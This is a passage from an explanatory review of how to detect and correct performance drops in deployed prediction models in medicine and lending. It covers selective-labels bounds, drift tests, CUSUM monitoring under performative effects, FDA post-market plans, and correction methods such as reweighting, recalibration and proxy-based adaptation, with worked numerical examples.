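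Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Hidden differences between applicants who took loans and those who didn't are likely because applicants could turn down an offer, for example if another bank made a better one.

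They assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar borrowers, and varied the maximum ratio between the two risks. With a ratio of 1, meaning no hidden difference, a credit score trained only on funded loans had an AUROC of 0.637. With a maximum of 1.5, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The score's prediction error was 0.143 with a ratio of 1, and between 0.138 and 0.182 with a maximum of 2. (The paper calls these mean squared errors, but they are probably square roots of them. Predicting 2% for everyone would give a mean squared error of about 0.02, whose square root is 0.14.)

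The choice of limit would also affect who got a loan. The researchers built a second score from the highest default risk that a maximum ratio of 2 allows. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would change 10.1% of its decisions.

Some conclusions were less sensitive than others to hidden differences between borrowers and applicants without a loan. The original score's error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. This gap could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, and a bank can discuss whether that ratio is plausible. The two income groups' AUROCs were close even assuming no hidden differences, at 0.616 and 0.603, so whether the score performed worse for poorer applicants depended on the measure.

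These bounds cover hidden selection within one population, so they would not account for a recession that made every kind of borrower more likely to default.

### Worst-case evaluation

A developer who does not yet know where a model will be used has no inputs from the new setting with which to correct a performance estimate. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use data from the original setting to calculate how badly a model would do under the worst change of a chosen kind and size. The analyst picks some variables whose distribution must stay fixed, such as patients' ages and diagnoses, and others whose distribution may change among patients of the same age and diagnosis, such as whether a doctor orders a test. The method then finds the subset of the data, of a given size, on which the model does worst, taking the same proportion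 of each kind of patient so that the mix of ages and diagnoses stays the same.

Suppose that among patients of the same age and diagnosis, 20% had a certain test. The model's error rate is 30% for them and 10% for the rest, or 14% overall. The worst half of these patients includes everyone who had the test and some who did not. In that half, 40% had the test, so the error rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. Evaluating the worst half covers hospitals where any group of these patients is up to twice as common. Evaluating the worst fifth also covers a hospital where all of them have the test, and the error rate there is 30%.

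Subbaswamy and colleagues applied this to a sepsis model trained on emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's evaluation data also had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's accuracy on that part roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The worst cases also had a weaker link between sepsis and testing, which suggests that the model would do worse where doctors test widely rather than selectively. Even so, doubling the testing rate lowered accuracy only slightly.

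This is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two hospitals in the same network. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis. A model that never predicted sepsis would be 97.9% accurate, and a small fall in accuracy could hide many missed cases.

The method can change how common the situations in the data are, but it cannot add new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care. Extreme shifts also leave few patients on whom to measure performance, which makes the estimate less certain.

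A worst-case estimate can also be too pessimistic to be useful. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which the worst possible change is for doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper describes each shift with a few parameters, such as the change in testing rates, so that analysts can restrict the search for the worst case to realistic values.

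### A precise estimate or a wide range?

The age example shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions. The table applies limits like those of Rambachan and colleagues to the model's error rate, while keeping the assumption that the error rate at each age is the same in the target.

| Assumed error rate of people without labels, compared with labelled people of the same age | Error in the target |
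|---|---|
| The same | 0.20 |
| The same to twice as high | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| No limit | 0.09 to 0.49 |

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) compares the accuracy and fairness of possible decision rules. It obtains exact answers if the records explain who has a label, but only ranges if a judge or other decision-maker also relied on unrecorded information.

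A hospital that would accept an error rate of up to 0.35 could use the model whichever of the first two assumptions held. If its limit were 0.25, it could use the model under the first assumption, but under the second it could not tell whether the error rate was acceptable. The precise estimate is then only as reliable as the argument that doctors' decisions to test depended only on information in the records. That argument is stronger when a written rule determined who got the test than when doctors used their own judgement.

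Labelling people at random would narrow the range, but collecting more labels in the usual way would not, because they would come from the same kinds of people as before. In the last row of the table, old people without labels account for 0.35 of the 0.40 width. Testing a random 100 of them would estimate their error rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, and reduce the 0.35 to about 0.07. A hospital could do this with 100 extra blood tests, but a bank would have to lend to some applicants whom it would normally reject.

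## How can a drop be detected when the model changes the outcomes it predicts?

Comparing a deployed model's predictions with actual outcomes can mislead, because a decision-support model is meant to change decisions, and those decisions change the outcomes. If a hospital treats the patients whom a model flags and the treatment works, fewer of them fall ill than the model predicted, so a useful model can appear inaccurate. To check whether the model is really inaccurate, the hospital must know which patients it treated and estimate what would have happened to them without treatment.

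The usual monitoring methods test whether the inputs have changed, track errors as outcomes arrive, or estimate errors beforehand. These methods don't detect a drop in performance when the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

### Testing for changed inputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to test whether new records come from the same distribution as old ones. Comparing records directly is hard when each has thousands of inputs, so most of the methods condense the records first. The best method overall used a classifier's own outputs:

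1. Run the classifier on old records that it did not see in training and on new records, and keep the probabilities it gives.
2. For each output, find the share of old and of new records at or below every value, and take the largest gap between the two shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test).
3. Raise an alarm if any gap is too large to be due to chance. Ten outputs give ten chances of a false alarm, so each test uses a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% (the Bonferroni correction).

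A risk model has only one output. In the earlier pneumonia example, 80% of patients at the source hospital had the lower score, compared with 5% in the specialist unit, a gap of 75 percentage points. With 100 patients from each, any gap above about 19 points would be significant at the 5% level.

Rabanser and colleagues altered images of digits and everyday objects in various ways and counted how often this method noticed.

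| New images | All changes | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 54% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

An alarm does not mean that the model has become worse. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers found a highly significant but harmless difference between the training and test images, due partly to sixes that slanted differently. In another dataset, the new images showed objects from unfamiliar angles, which set off the alarm but did not reduce accuracy.

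To check whether the original model's accuracy had dropped, researchers trained a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. They then obtained true labels for the records it was most confident were new and measured the original model's accuracy on those. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the records. However, because the labeled records were the most unusual, this method may underestimate the model's accuracy on the rest.

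Input tests can also miss a model's failure. In the frailty example, the true risk doubled while the recorded inputs stayed the same.

Repeating a test causes false alarms too. A hospital that ran an independent test every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed.

### Tracking errors as outcomes arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores harmless changes and allows people to look at the results as often as they like. It works as follows:

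1. Choose a measure of error with a fixed maximum, such as the error rate or the Brier score, and the largest increase that would be acceptable.
2. From held-out source records, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the model's original error.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower confidence bound L on its current error.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U plus the acceptable increase.

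An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the analyst decides in advance when to calculate it. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a bound designed to have a 10% error rate soon exceeded it when they recalculated the bound after every observation. Their method uses a wider bound that holds at all times simultaneously. If U and L each have a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

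Suppose a model's error rate was 14% in the source, the upper bound U on that rate is 16.5%, and the hospital accepts an increase of 5 percentage points. The alarm goes off when L, the lower bound on the error rate after deployment, exceeds 21.5% (U plus 5 points). If the true error rate has risen to 25%, an ordinary lower bound would typically pass that level after about 600 outcomes, and the wider bound would need more.

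The test distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones in experiments on images. Blurring handwritten digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently set off the alarm, but shifting the digits did, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

If the error rate changes gradually, the method tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent decline. If the error rate stayed at 14% for 2,000 outcomes and then jumped to 25%, the average would not pass 21.5% until almost 4,300 more outcomes had arrived, even without sampling error.

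Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ outcomes. At δ = 5%, that minimum is only 20 outcomes, so a hospital that wanted at least 10,000 would have to set δ to 0.01%, which would delay real alarms.

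### Estimating error before outcomes arrive

An employment office that predicts long-term unemployment must wait a year for its outcomes. Until then, it can estimate the model's error from the predictions themselves, if it assumes that they are still calibrated:

1. For each person with predicted risk p, calculate the expected squared loss, p(1 − p).
2. Average this over everyone who currently uses the service.
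3. Compare the result with the same average in the source.

For the pneumonia model, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for lower-risk patients and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for higher-risk patients. The average is 0.070 with the source hospital's mix of patients and 0.154 with the specialist unit's. Both averages match the true losses because the two sites differ only by covariate shift.

If instead the death rate in the higher-risk group rises to 30%, the true loss increases from 0.070 to 0.082, but the estimate stays at 0.070. The method cannot detect an outcome shift because it assumes there is none. Reweighting old records and counterfactual model testing have the same weakness.

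A single estimate also gives no control over false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a way to test repeatedly for harmful shifts without outcomes. Any such method must assume some link between the inputs and the outcomes, so the hospital or office should still check the model against outcomes once they arrive.

### When a correct prediction looks wrong

A correct model can also look wrong when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication if untreated. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the 100 have the complication instead of 40. The model then seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and a system that tracks its errors could raise an alarm.

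A developer might respond by retraining the model on these outcomes. The new model would learn that such patients have a 20% risk and would stop flagging them. If each new model learns only from the latest round of patients, the predictions alternate:

| Model | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat these patients? | Complications per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 |
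| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 |

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses the term "performative bias" for the error that a model's earlier use introduces into its new training data. In the paper's simulation, bad outcomes fell from about 50% to about 3% when people acted on the first model's warnings. The paper estimates that replacing that model with a naively retrained one would raise the rate by 47 percentage points, back to about 50%.

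They also prove that inputs and outcomes collected while a model is in use are not enough to determine what would have happened without it. In the example, 20 complications could mean that the treatment works, or that it does nothing and patients' underlying risk has halved. In the second case, the model really has become wrong, and doctors are treating patients for no benefit.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

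The opposite error occurs when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose that very ill patients have a 50% risk of death with a treatment and a 70% risk without it. In the past, doctors treated half of these patients, so a model correctly predicts a 60% risk. Doctors who see this prediction decide that the treatment is probably futile and stop giving it, and the death rate rises to 70%.

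After retraining, the model predicts a 70% risk of death and is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital also has 100 patients with a 10% risk, whose care has not changed, the AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.81 because the two groups' death rates are further apart. The model scores well on both measures, but in the 70% group, 20 more patients in every 100 die than if doctors had treated them all.

Tracking the retrained model's errors would not reveal a problem. The hospital could discover the harm only by comparing deaths with what they would have been under a different policy. Boeken and colleagues call the average difference between outcomes with and without the system its deployment effect. For the retrained model, this effect is 10 extra deaths per 100 patients compared with past practice. In the complication example, it is 20 fewer complications, assuming nobody would have got the treatment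 without the score.

### Monitoring untreated patients

A simple way to avoid the effect of treatment is to check the model only on untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, examined when this works. One of their examples is TREWS, a sepsis system that predicts the risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors respond to its warnings by giving antibiotics, so the patients still on standard care are mostly those with low scores.

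Overall error rates are misleading when a model's predictions affect who gets treated. Suppose a model correctly estimates the risk for 200 patients, 100 at 10% and 100 at 40%. At first, doctors treat 20 of the higher-risk patients, and the average squared loss among everyone left untreated is 0.157. Later, they trust the model more and treat 90 of them. The loss falls to 0.104, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. An apparent improvement of this size could hide a real decline in the model's performance.

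Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 10% of the untreated patients with a 10% score and 40% of those with a 40% score have the event, whether doctors treat 20 higher-risk patients or 90. This approach is valid under either of two assumptions:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same score, whether a doctor gives treatment is unrelated to what would happen without it. If doctors also use other recorded information, the monitor can compare patients who are alike in that respect too.
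- Constant selection bias: doctors may use unrecorded information, but at each score the difference in untreated risk between all patients and those left untreated stays the same over time.

Suppose doctors can see which patients with a 40% score are sickest, and treat those. The risk without treatment might then be 40% for the whole group but only 30% for the patients who go untreated. If the 30% later rises to 45% and the gap between the two figures is still 10 points, the risk for the whole group has risen from 40% to 55%. But if doctors become better at choosing the sickest patients, the 30% will fall even though nothing is wrong with the model. Someone who has only the records of untreated patients cannot distinguish this from a real change in the whole group's risk.

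The monitoring procedure is a type of cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, a tool that factories have long used to notice when a process drifts. In outline:

1. Use an initial group of untreated patients, during a period when the model is presumably stable, to estimate how often the event follows each score.
2. For each later untreated patient, subtract the expected risk from the outcome (1 or 0), using only earlier patients to estimate the expected risk.
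3. Add up these differences from every possible starting point to the present, and keep the largest total in either direction. (The full method also weights the differences, to detect changes that affect some scores more than others.)
4. Simulate many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and set the alarm limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays at a chosen level.

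If the expected risk is 40% and the true risk has risen to 55%, each patient adds 0.15 to the total on average. After 50 patients the total is about 7.5, roughly twice its usual random variation. Because the method tests every possible starting point, a long good period does not dilute a recent change as it does in a running average.

In simulations with a 10% false-alarm limit, the researchers varied how closely doctors followed the model. The model's performance declined most among patients with the highest scores, whom doctors were also most likely to treat, so greater trust in the model delayed detection. The CUSUM detected the decline more often than two alternatives when trust was low or medium, and about as often as the better of them when trust was high.

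The weaker alternative tracked the overall Brier score, weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by their probability of going untreated. It never detected the decline when trust was high, even when given the true probabilities. Very few high-risk patients then went untreated, and their weights were so large that chance variation in their outcomes could hide a real change.

The researchers also applied the CUSUM to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used the next 200 patients to set the baseline and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The alarm went off in late 2020. Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons, including changes in how anti-nausea drugs were given, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic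 and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health.

This is weak evidence that the method works in practice. The researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and assumed conditional exchangeability, and nobody knows whether or when the model got worse. If the new drug habits also changed which patients went untreated at a given score, that alone could have set off the alarm. A continually retrained version of the model set off no alarm from October 2020 onwards, but its AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, so it could hardly distinguish patients who would have the outcome from those who would not.

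### Recording what doctors did

Boeken and colleagues use treated patients as well, provided that the hospital records each treatment and everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The hospital must also find out what doctors would have done without the score. It can ask them to write down their intended treatment before they see the score.

Suppose doctors treat 90 of the 100 patients with a 40% untreated risk, and chance determines which 10 miss out. The hospital can then estimate the risk without the system in three steps:

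1. Estimate the risk for each treatment from the live records. Here it is 20% with treatment and 40% without.
2. Apply these risks to the intended treatments. If doctors would have treated only 10 of the 100 before seeing the score, the average is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38%.
3. Train the new model to predict this average from the patients' inputs.

The retrained model predicts 38% and still flags these patients, whereas naive retraining would give 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%. The 16-point difference is also an estimate of how much the system helps.

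The 38% is the risk under usual care, slightly below the untreated risk of 40%. The gap is much larger for some patients, such as those with asthma in the pneumonia records.

A hospital can use the same method before it deploys a model. One doctor sees the score and records the treatment they would prescribe, while another, who has not seen it, decides what the patient gets. The hospital can then estimate how the score would change treatments and outcomes without exposing patients to its mistakes.

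### What each remedy costs

Randomly hiding some scores requires the fewest assumptions. Patients with hidden scores show what happens without the system, and comparing them with the rest shows whether it helps. But in the complication example, every patient whose score is hidden could lose a treatment that halves their risk. To estimate the 40% risk to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would have to hide about 370 scores. If none of those patients got the treatment, about 74 would have a complication that the treatment would have prevented. To estimate the risk to within 10 points, the hospital would have to hide only about 92 scores, and about 18 patients would have a preventable complication.

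Boeken and colleagues say that such experiments are often neither desirable nor ethical when the stakes are high. This objection is strongest when there is good evidence that the score helps, but that evidence does not exist for most medical AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. As long as nobody knows whether a score helps or harms, hiding it from some patients is easier to defend than showing it to all.

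| Remedy | What it estimates | Main assumption | Ethical cost | Statistical or practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the score for random patients | Risk under usual care; effect of the system | Doctors treat patients with hidden scores as they would have without the system | Some patients may miss a useful warning | Few patients per risk level; doctors may have learned from earlier scores |
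| Record actual and intended treatments | Risk under usual care; effect of the system | The records contain every confounder | Low, if doctors see the score before they act | Extra work; intentions may differ from what doctors would really do |
| Model untreated risk from past treatment decisions | Risk if untreated | No unobserved confounding; some similar patients went untreated | None from data collection, but wrong estimates can harm patients | Very few untreated patients if doctors follow the model closely |
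| Monitor calibration among untreated patients | Changes in untreated risk at each score | Conditional exchangeability or constant selection bias | None from data collection, but slow alarms can harm patients | Slow to detect problems in patients whom doctors usually treat |

The last three remedies become less precise as doctors rely more on the model. If doctors treat 95% of flagged patients, the hospital must wait for 2,000 flagged patients to get 100 untreated ones, and those 100 are probably unusual. If doctors treat everyone above the threshold, the hospital has no records of untreated patients from the group that matters most. Hiding scores at random is then the only remedy in the table that could supply the missing outcomes. A hospital could limit the harm by hiding scores only for patients just above the threshold.

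### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to collect evidence on how devices perform after deployment, but it is still developing its requirements. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, how they respond when performance declines and what should trigger a closer evaluation. The FDA said that most current evaluation relies on retrospective testing or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It also said that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

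In its reply to the FDA, the American Hospital Association encouraged the agency to set standards for monitoring by vendors and developers, with stricter expectations for riskier devices (AHA, 2025). As of October 2026, the FDA planned to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the following year (Taylor, 2026).

Manufacturers may make certain updates to AI software without a new submission if they follow a change plan and tests that the FDA has agreed to in advance, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Accelerating Adoption of Digital Health Technologies by Use of Real-World Evidence*. For a model that influences treatment, the plan should specify how retraining will account for patients whom doctors treated because of earlier predictions. Otherwise, a manufacturer could follow its plan exactly and still produce a model that stops flagging people who need help.

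The FDA has also hired ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026, and ECRI (2026) confirmed it on 3 December. Schabacker said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He also argued that before introducing a tool, a hospital should decide who has the authority to intervene, since an alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it.

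Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will recruit until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish results on public dashboards. ECRI separately asks clinicians to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. These reports can reveal faults that no statistical test was designed to detect, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

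In its request, the FDA asked how patterns of use affect performance, but not how to judge a device whose warnings change the outcome. The agency is aware of the problem, since four of its staff worked on the study by Feng and colleagues. The problem could make a public dashboard very misleading. Suppose two hospitals use a model that correctly gives patients a 40% risk of a complication without treatment. The first treats those patients and records 20 complications per 100, while the second ignores the warnings and records 40. A dashboard that compared predictions with outcomes would show the model as perfectly calibrated at the second hospital and failing at the first, where acting on its warnings prevented half the complications.

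## Which correction suits which cause?

If only the mix of people has changed, developers can correct a model by reweighting its old training records. If people with the same recorded inputs now have a different risk, developers usually need outcomes from the target population. Updating the model with those outcomes is the most dependable correction. Methods that don't use such outcomes depend on strong assumptions about what has stayed the same, and in tests on real records they have often done no better than ordinary training.

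### Reweighting for covariate shift

The weights that correct an error estimate for covariate shift can also be used to train a model. Each source record gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) and p(x) are again the shares of the target and the source with inputs x. The developer then chooses the model with the smallest average weighted loss on the source records, which is an estimate of its target risk.

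Suppose 10% of young people and 30% of old people have the outcome, and the source is 80% young while the target is half young. A model that gives everyone the same prediction would predict 14% after training on the source. Weighting young people by 0.625 and old people by 2.5 would raise that to 20%, the correct average for the target. A model that treats the two groups separately would predict 10% and 30% with or without weights. Reweighting therefore helps mainly when a model is too simple to capture how risk depends on the inputs.

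Large weights make the result less precise. With n source records, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of this size:

Effective sample size = n / E_source[w(X)²] = n / Σ [q(x)² / p(x)]

If half the target is old, 1,000 source records are worth far less when the source contains few old people:

| Share of source who are old | Weight of each old person | Effective sample size |
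|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 2% | 25 | 78 |
| 0.2% | 250 | 8 |

In the last row, two old people determine half the result. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance this causes but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

Reweighting can also make predictions worse if the shift is not a covariate shift. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) simulated a hidden subgroup that grew from 10% of the source to 90% of the target. The original model's AUROC in the target was 0.686. Reweighting lowered it to 0.327, much worse than chance.

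### Recalibration and retraining for outcome shift

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks to match outcomes from the target. A common version fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

In the frailty example, the model predicted a 20% risk of death at a hospital where 40% of patients died. The odds of death were 0.67 instead of the predicted 0.25, so recalibration with b = 1 multiplies every patient's odds by 2.67. This raises a predicted risk of 5% to 12%.

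Recalibration fits only two numbers, so it needs few outcomes. But as long as b is positive, it leaves patients in the same order, so it cannot improve AUROC. It also fails when the change differs among people with the same score. If equal numbers of young and old patients score 20% and only the old patients' risk rises to 40%, recalibration gives everyone 30%, which is wrong for both groups. Retraining with age as an input can correct this, though it needs more outcomes. If doctors acted on the old model's predictions, the developer must also account for the treatments they gave, or the new model may stop flagging people who need help.

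There is one case in which target outcomes are unnecessary. If a disease becomes more common but sick and healthy people look the same as before, the developer can work out its new frequency from the model's alerts, using a method by Lipton and colleagues that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues build on. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 10% of source patients are sick. If it flags 24% of target patients, the share s who are sick there satisfies:

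0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24

The solution is 20%. The odds of disease have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, so the developer multiplies every patient's odds by 2.25.

### How much local data does each strategy need?

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared five ways to bring a sepsis model to a new site, using 216,536 intensive care stays. The stays came from one Swiss database (HiRID) and two American ones (MIMIC-IV and eICU). The models predicted sepsis six hours ahead. The researchers tested three kinds of neural network on four pairs of source and target, with between 5% and 100% of the target's training data. The strategies were:

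- Direct use: apply the source model unchanged.
- Transfer: start from the source model and continue training on target data. Fine-tuning updates only the network's final layers, while retraining updates all of it.
- Target training: build a new model from target data alone.
- Supervised domain adaptation: train on records and outcomes from both sites, with a penalty that pushes the network to represent the two populations similarly.
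- Fusion: pool the records from both sites and train as usual.

| Target stays available for training | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Supervised domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Fusion by AUROC; target training by a measure that gives more weight to false alerts |

Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier research, consistently did worse than the best alternatives, probably because it cannot change how the earlier layers process the raw measurements. But part of the gap may come from the training settings, because the researchers gave retraining a lower learning rate and stronger protection against overfitting, and left most of fine-tuning's settings unchanged.

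When local data is very scarce, a model trained elsewhere and used unchanged can outperform a new one trained locally. The table shows AUROCs for convolutional networks, the most reliable of the three kinds of model.

| Source and target | Source model unchanged | New model, 5% of target data | New model, 20% | New model, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
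| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.702 |

At HiRID, 5% of the training data is about 1,200 stays, of which fewer than 80 involved sepsis.

The boundaries of 8,000 and 32,000 stays are rough. HiRID has only 24,055 training stays, so it never appears in the largest category, and differences between hospitals may look like differences in the amount of data. Tranchellini and colleagues also found that values for one type of white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because laboratories reported them differently. A hospital should correct such differences in the data before training a model.

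More data from elsewhere does not always help. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) trained a model on American records, Dutch records or both.

| Training data | AUROC on American patients | AUROC on Dutch patients |
|---|---|---|
| The other country only | 0.595 | 0.765 |
| Both countries | 0.746 | 0.844 |
| The same country only | 0.83 | 0.885 |

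Pooling recovered much of the loss, but local training did best in both countries. The comparison with the 0.83 is less exact because that figure comes from an earlier study of the same model. On the two test sets combined, the pooled model's AUROC was 0.860, higher than on either set alone. This is probably because septic shock was much more common in the American data, so a model could score well partly by detecting which country a patient came from.

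Outcome data from the target population seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied changes over time at one Boston hospital, using models that predicted death, long stays, ventilation and sepsis in intensive care. Performance dropped most for sepsis, where a model trained on patients from 2008–2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower in 2017–2019 than a model trained on patients from those years. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than it had in its original period.

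The researchers then trained models on data from 2008–2016 with algorithms that look for patterns that stay stable from one period to the next. Some of these algorithms also used 100 to 1,500 records from 2017–2019, without outcomes. None reliably beat ordinary training on the same years. Adding the data from 2011–2016 to the oldest records raised AUROC by up to 0.049.

MMD and CORAL, two of the penalties that failed in this study, did well in the comparison by Tranchellini and colleagues. The networks in that comparison also learned from target outcomes, which show whether the shared representation still predicts sepsis at the new site. Another difference is that this study compares years, while theirs compares hospitals.

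### Proxies for a hidden subgroup

When a hidden subgroup becomes more common, developers without target outcomes may be able to use a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. The method assumes latent shift: the subgroup's share changes, but within each subgroup everything else stays the same. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the correct prediction for the target is then:

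q(Y|X) ∝ Σᵤ p(Y|X, u) × p(u|X) × q(u)/p(u)

The ratio q(u)/p(u) is how many times as common subgroup u is in the target as in the source.

In the earlier example, 60% of frail patients and 20% of others are confused on arrival. Suppose the source hospital recorded frailty but the target did not. If s is the share of the target's patients who are frail, and half of its patients are confused, then 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.5, so s is 75%, compared with 25% at the source. Half of the confused patients at the source are frail. Multiplying the frail half by 3 (75/25) and the other half by 1/3 (25/75), then rescaling, shows that 90% of confused patients at the target are frail. The risk for confused patients at the target is therefore 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%, which is correct.

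If nobody recorded frailty at either hospital, the source records must contain two further variables:

- A proxy W that is related to the other variables only through the hidden subgroup. In the paper's example, the hidden variable is income and the proxy is the region where a patient lives.
- A concept C that carries all of the inputs' influence on the outcome within each subgroup. For raw records such as temperature and blood cultures, this might be a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread.

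An analyst can reconstruct the subgroups, without knowing what they are, from the way W, C, the inputs and the outcome vary together. This requires W and the inputs to have at least as many categories as there are subgroups. Each subgroup must also leave a distinct pattern in the data, and every subgroup in the target must exist in the source.

In the simulation where reweighting failed, the proxy method raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.813, compared with 0.919 for a model trained on target outcomes. But when the proxy was very noisy, another version of the method did worse than no correction.

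Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing the subgroups. They look for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each value of the proxy so that the average of these numbers equals the risk:

E[Y | x] = Σ_w h(w, x) × P(w | x)

The same function must work in several source populations. For example, take patients with identical inputs at two source hospitals, with walking sticks as a proxy for frailty:

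| | Patients with a stick | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Source hospital A | 30% | 20% |
| Source hospital B | 50% | 30% |
| Target | 70% | Unknown |

The two source hospitals give two equations, 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₀ = 20% and 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₀ = 30%. The solution is h₁ = 55% for patients with a stick and h₀ = 5% for the rest. The risk at the target is therefore 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 5% = 40%.

These figures match a hidden rule where 90% of frail patients and 10% of others use a stick, and 50% of frail patients and 10% of others die. Using the stick as an ordinary input would not be enough, because 40% of patients with a stick and 11% of the others die at hospital A, and applying those rates to the target gives only 31%.

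The target must record the proxy, and the proxy must relate to the hidden variable in the same way everywhere. If the target hospital gives out sticks more freely, the method overestimates the risk. The source hospitals must also differ enough that small measurement errors don't greatly change the estimate. If the measured death rate at hospital B were 1 point too high, the estimate for the target would be 42% instead of 40%. But if only 34% of B's patients had a stick and 22% died, the same 1-point error would raise the estimate to 50%. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of source populations is enough in general.

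Tsai and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, using age as the proxy. They resampled the X-rays to change the relationship between patients' sex and the absence of abnormal findings. A version that also used radiology reports as the concept recovered much of the lost performance. The version with two source populations and no concept did no better than similar models trained only on source data, possibly because two populations were not enough or were too alike.

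Some proxies cannot distinguish every hidden subgroup. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correct prediction can still be recovered if the source populations mix the distinguishable groups in sufficiently different ways. The proxy must still capture the differences that matter for the outcome, and nobody can test directly whether it does.

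### Preparing for an unknown target

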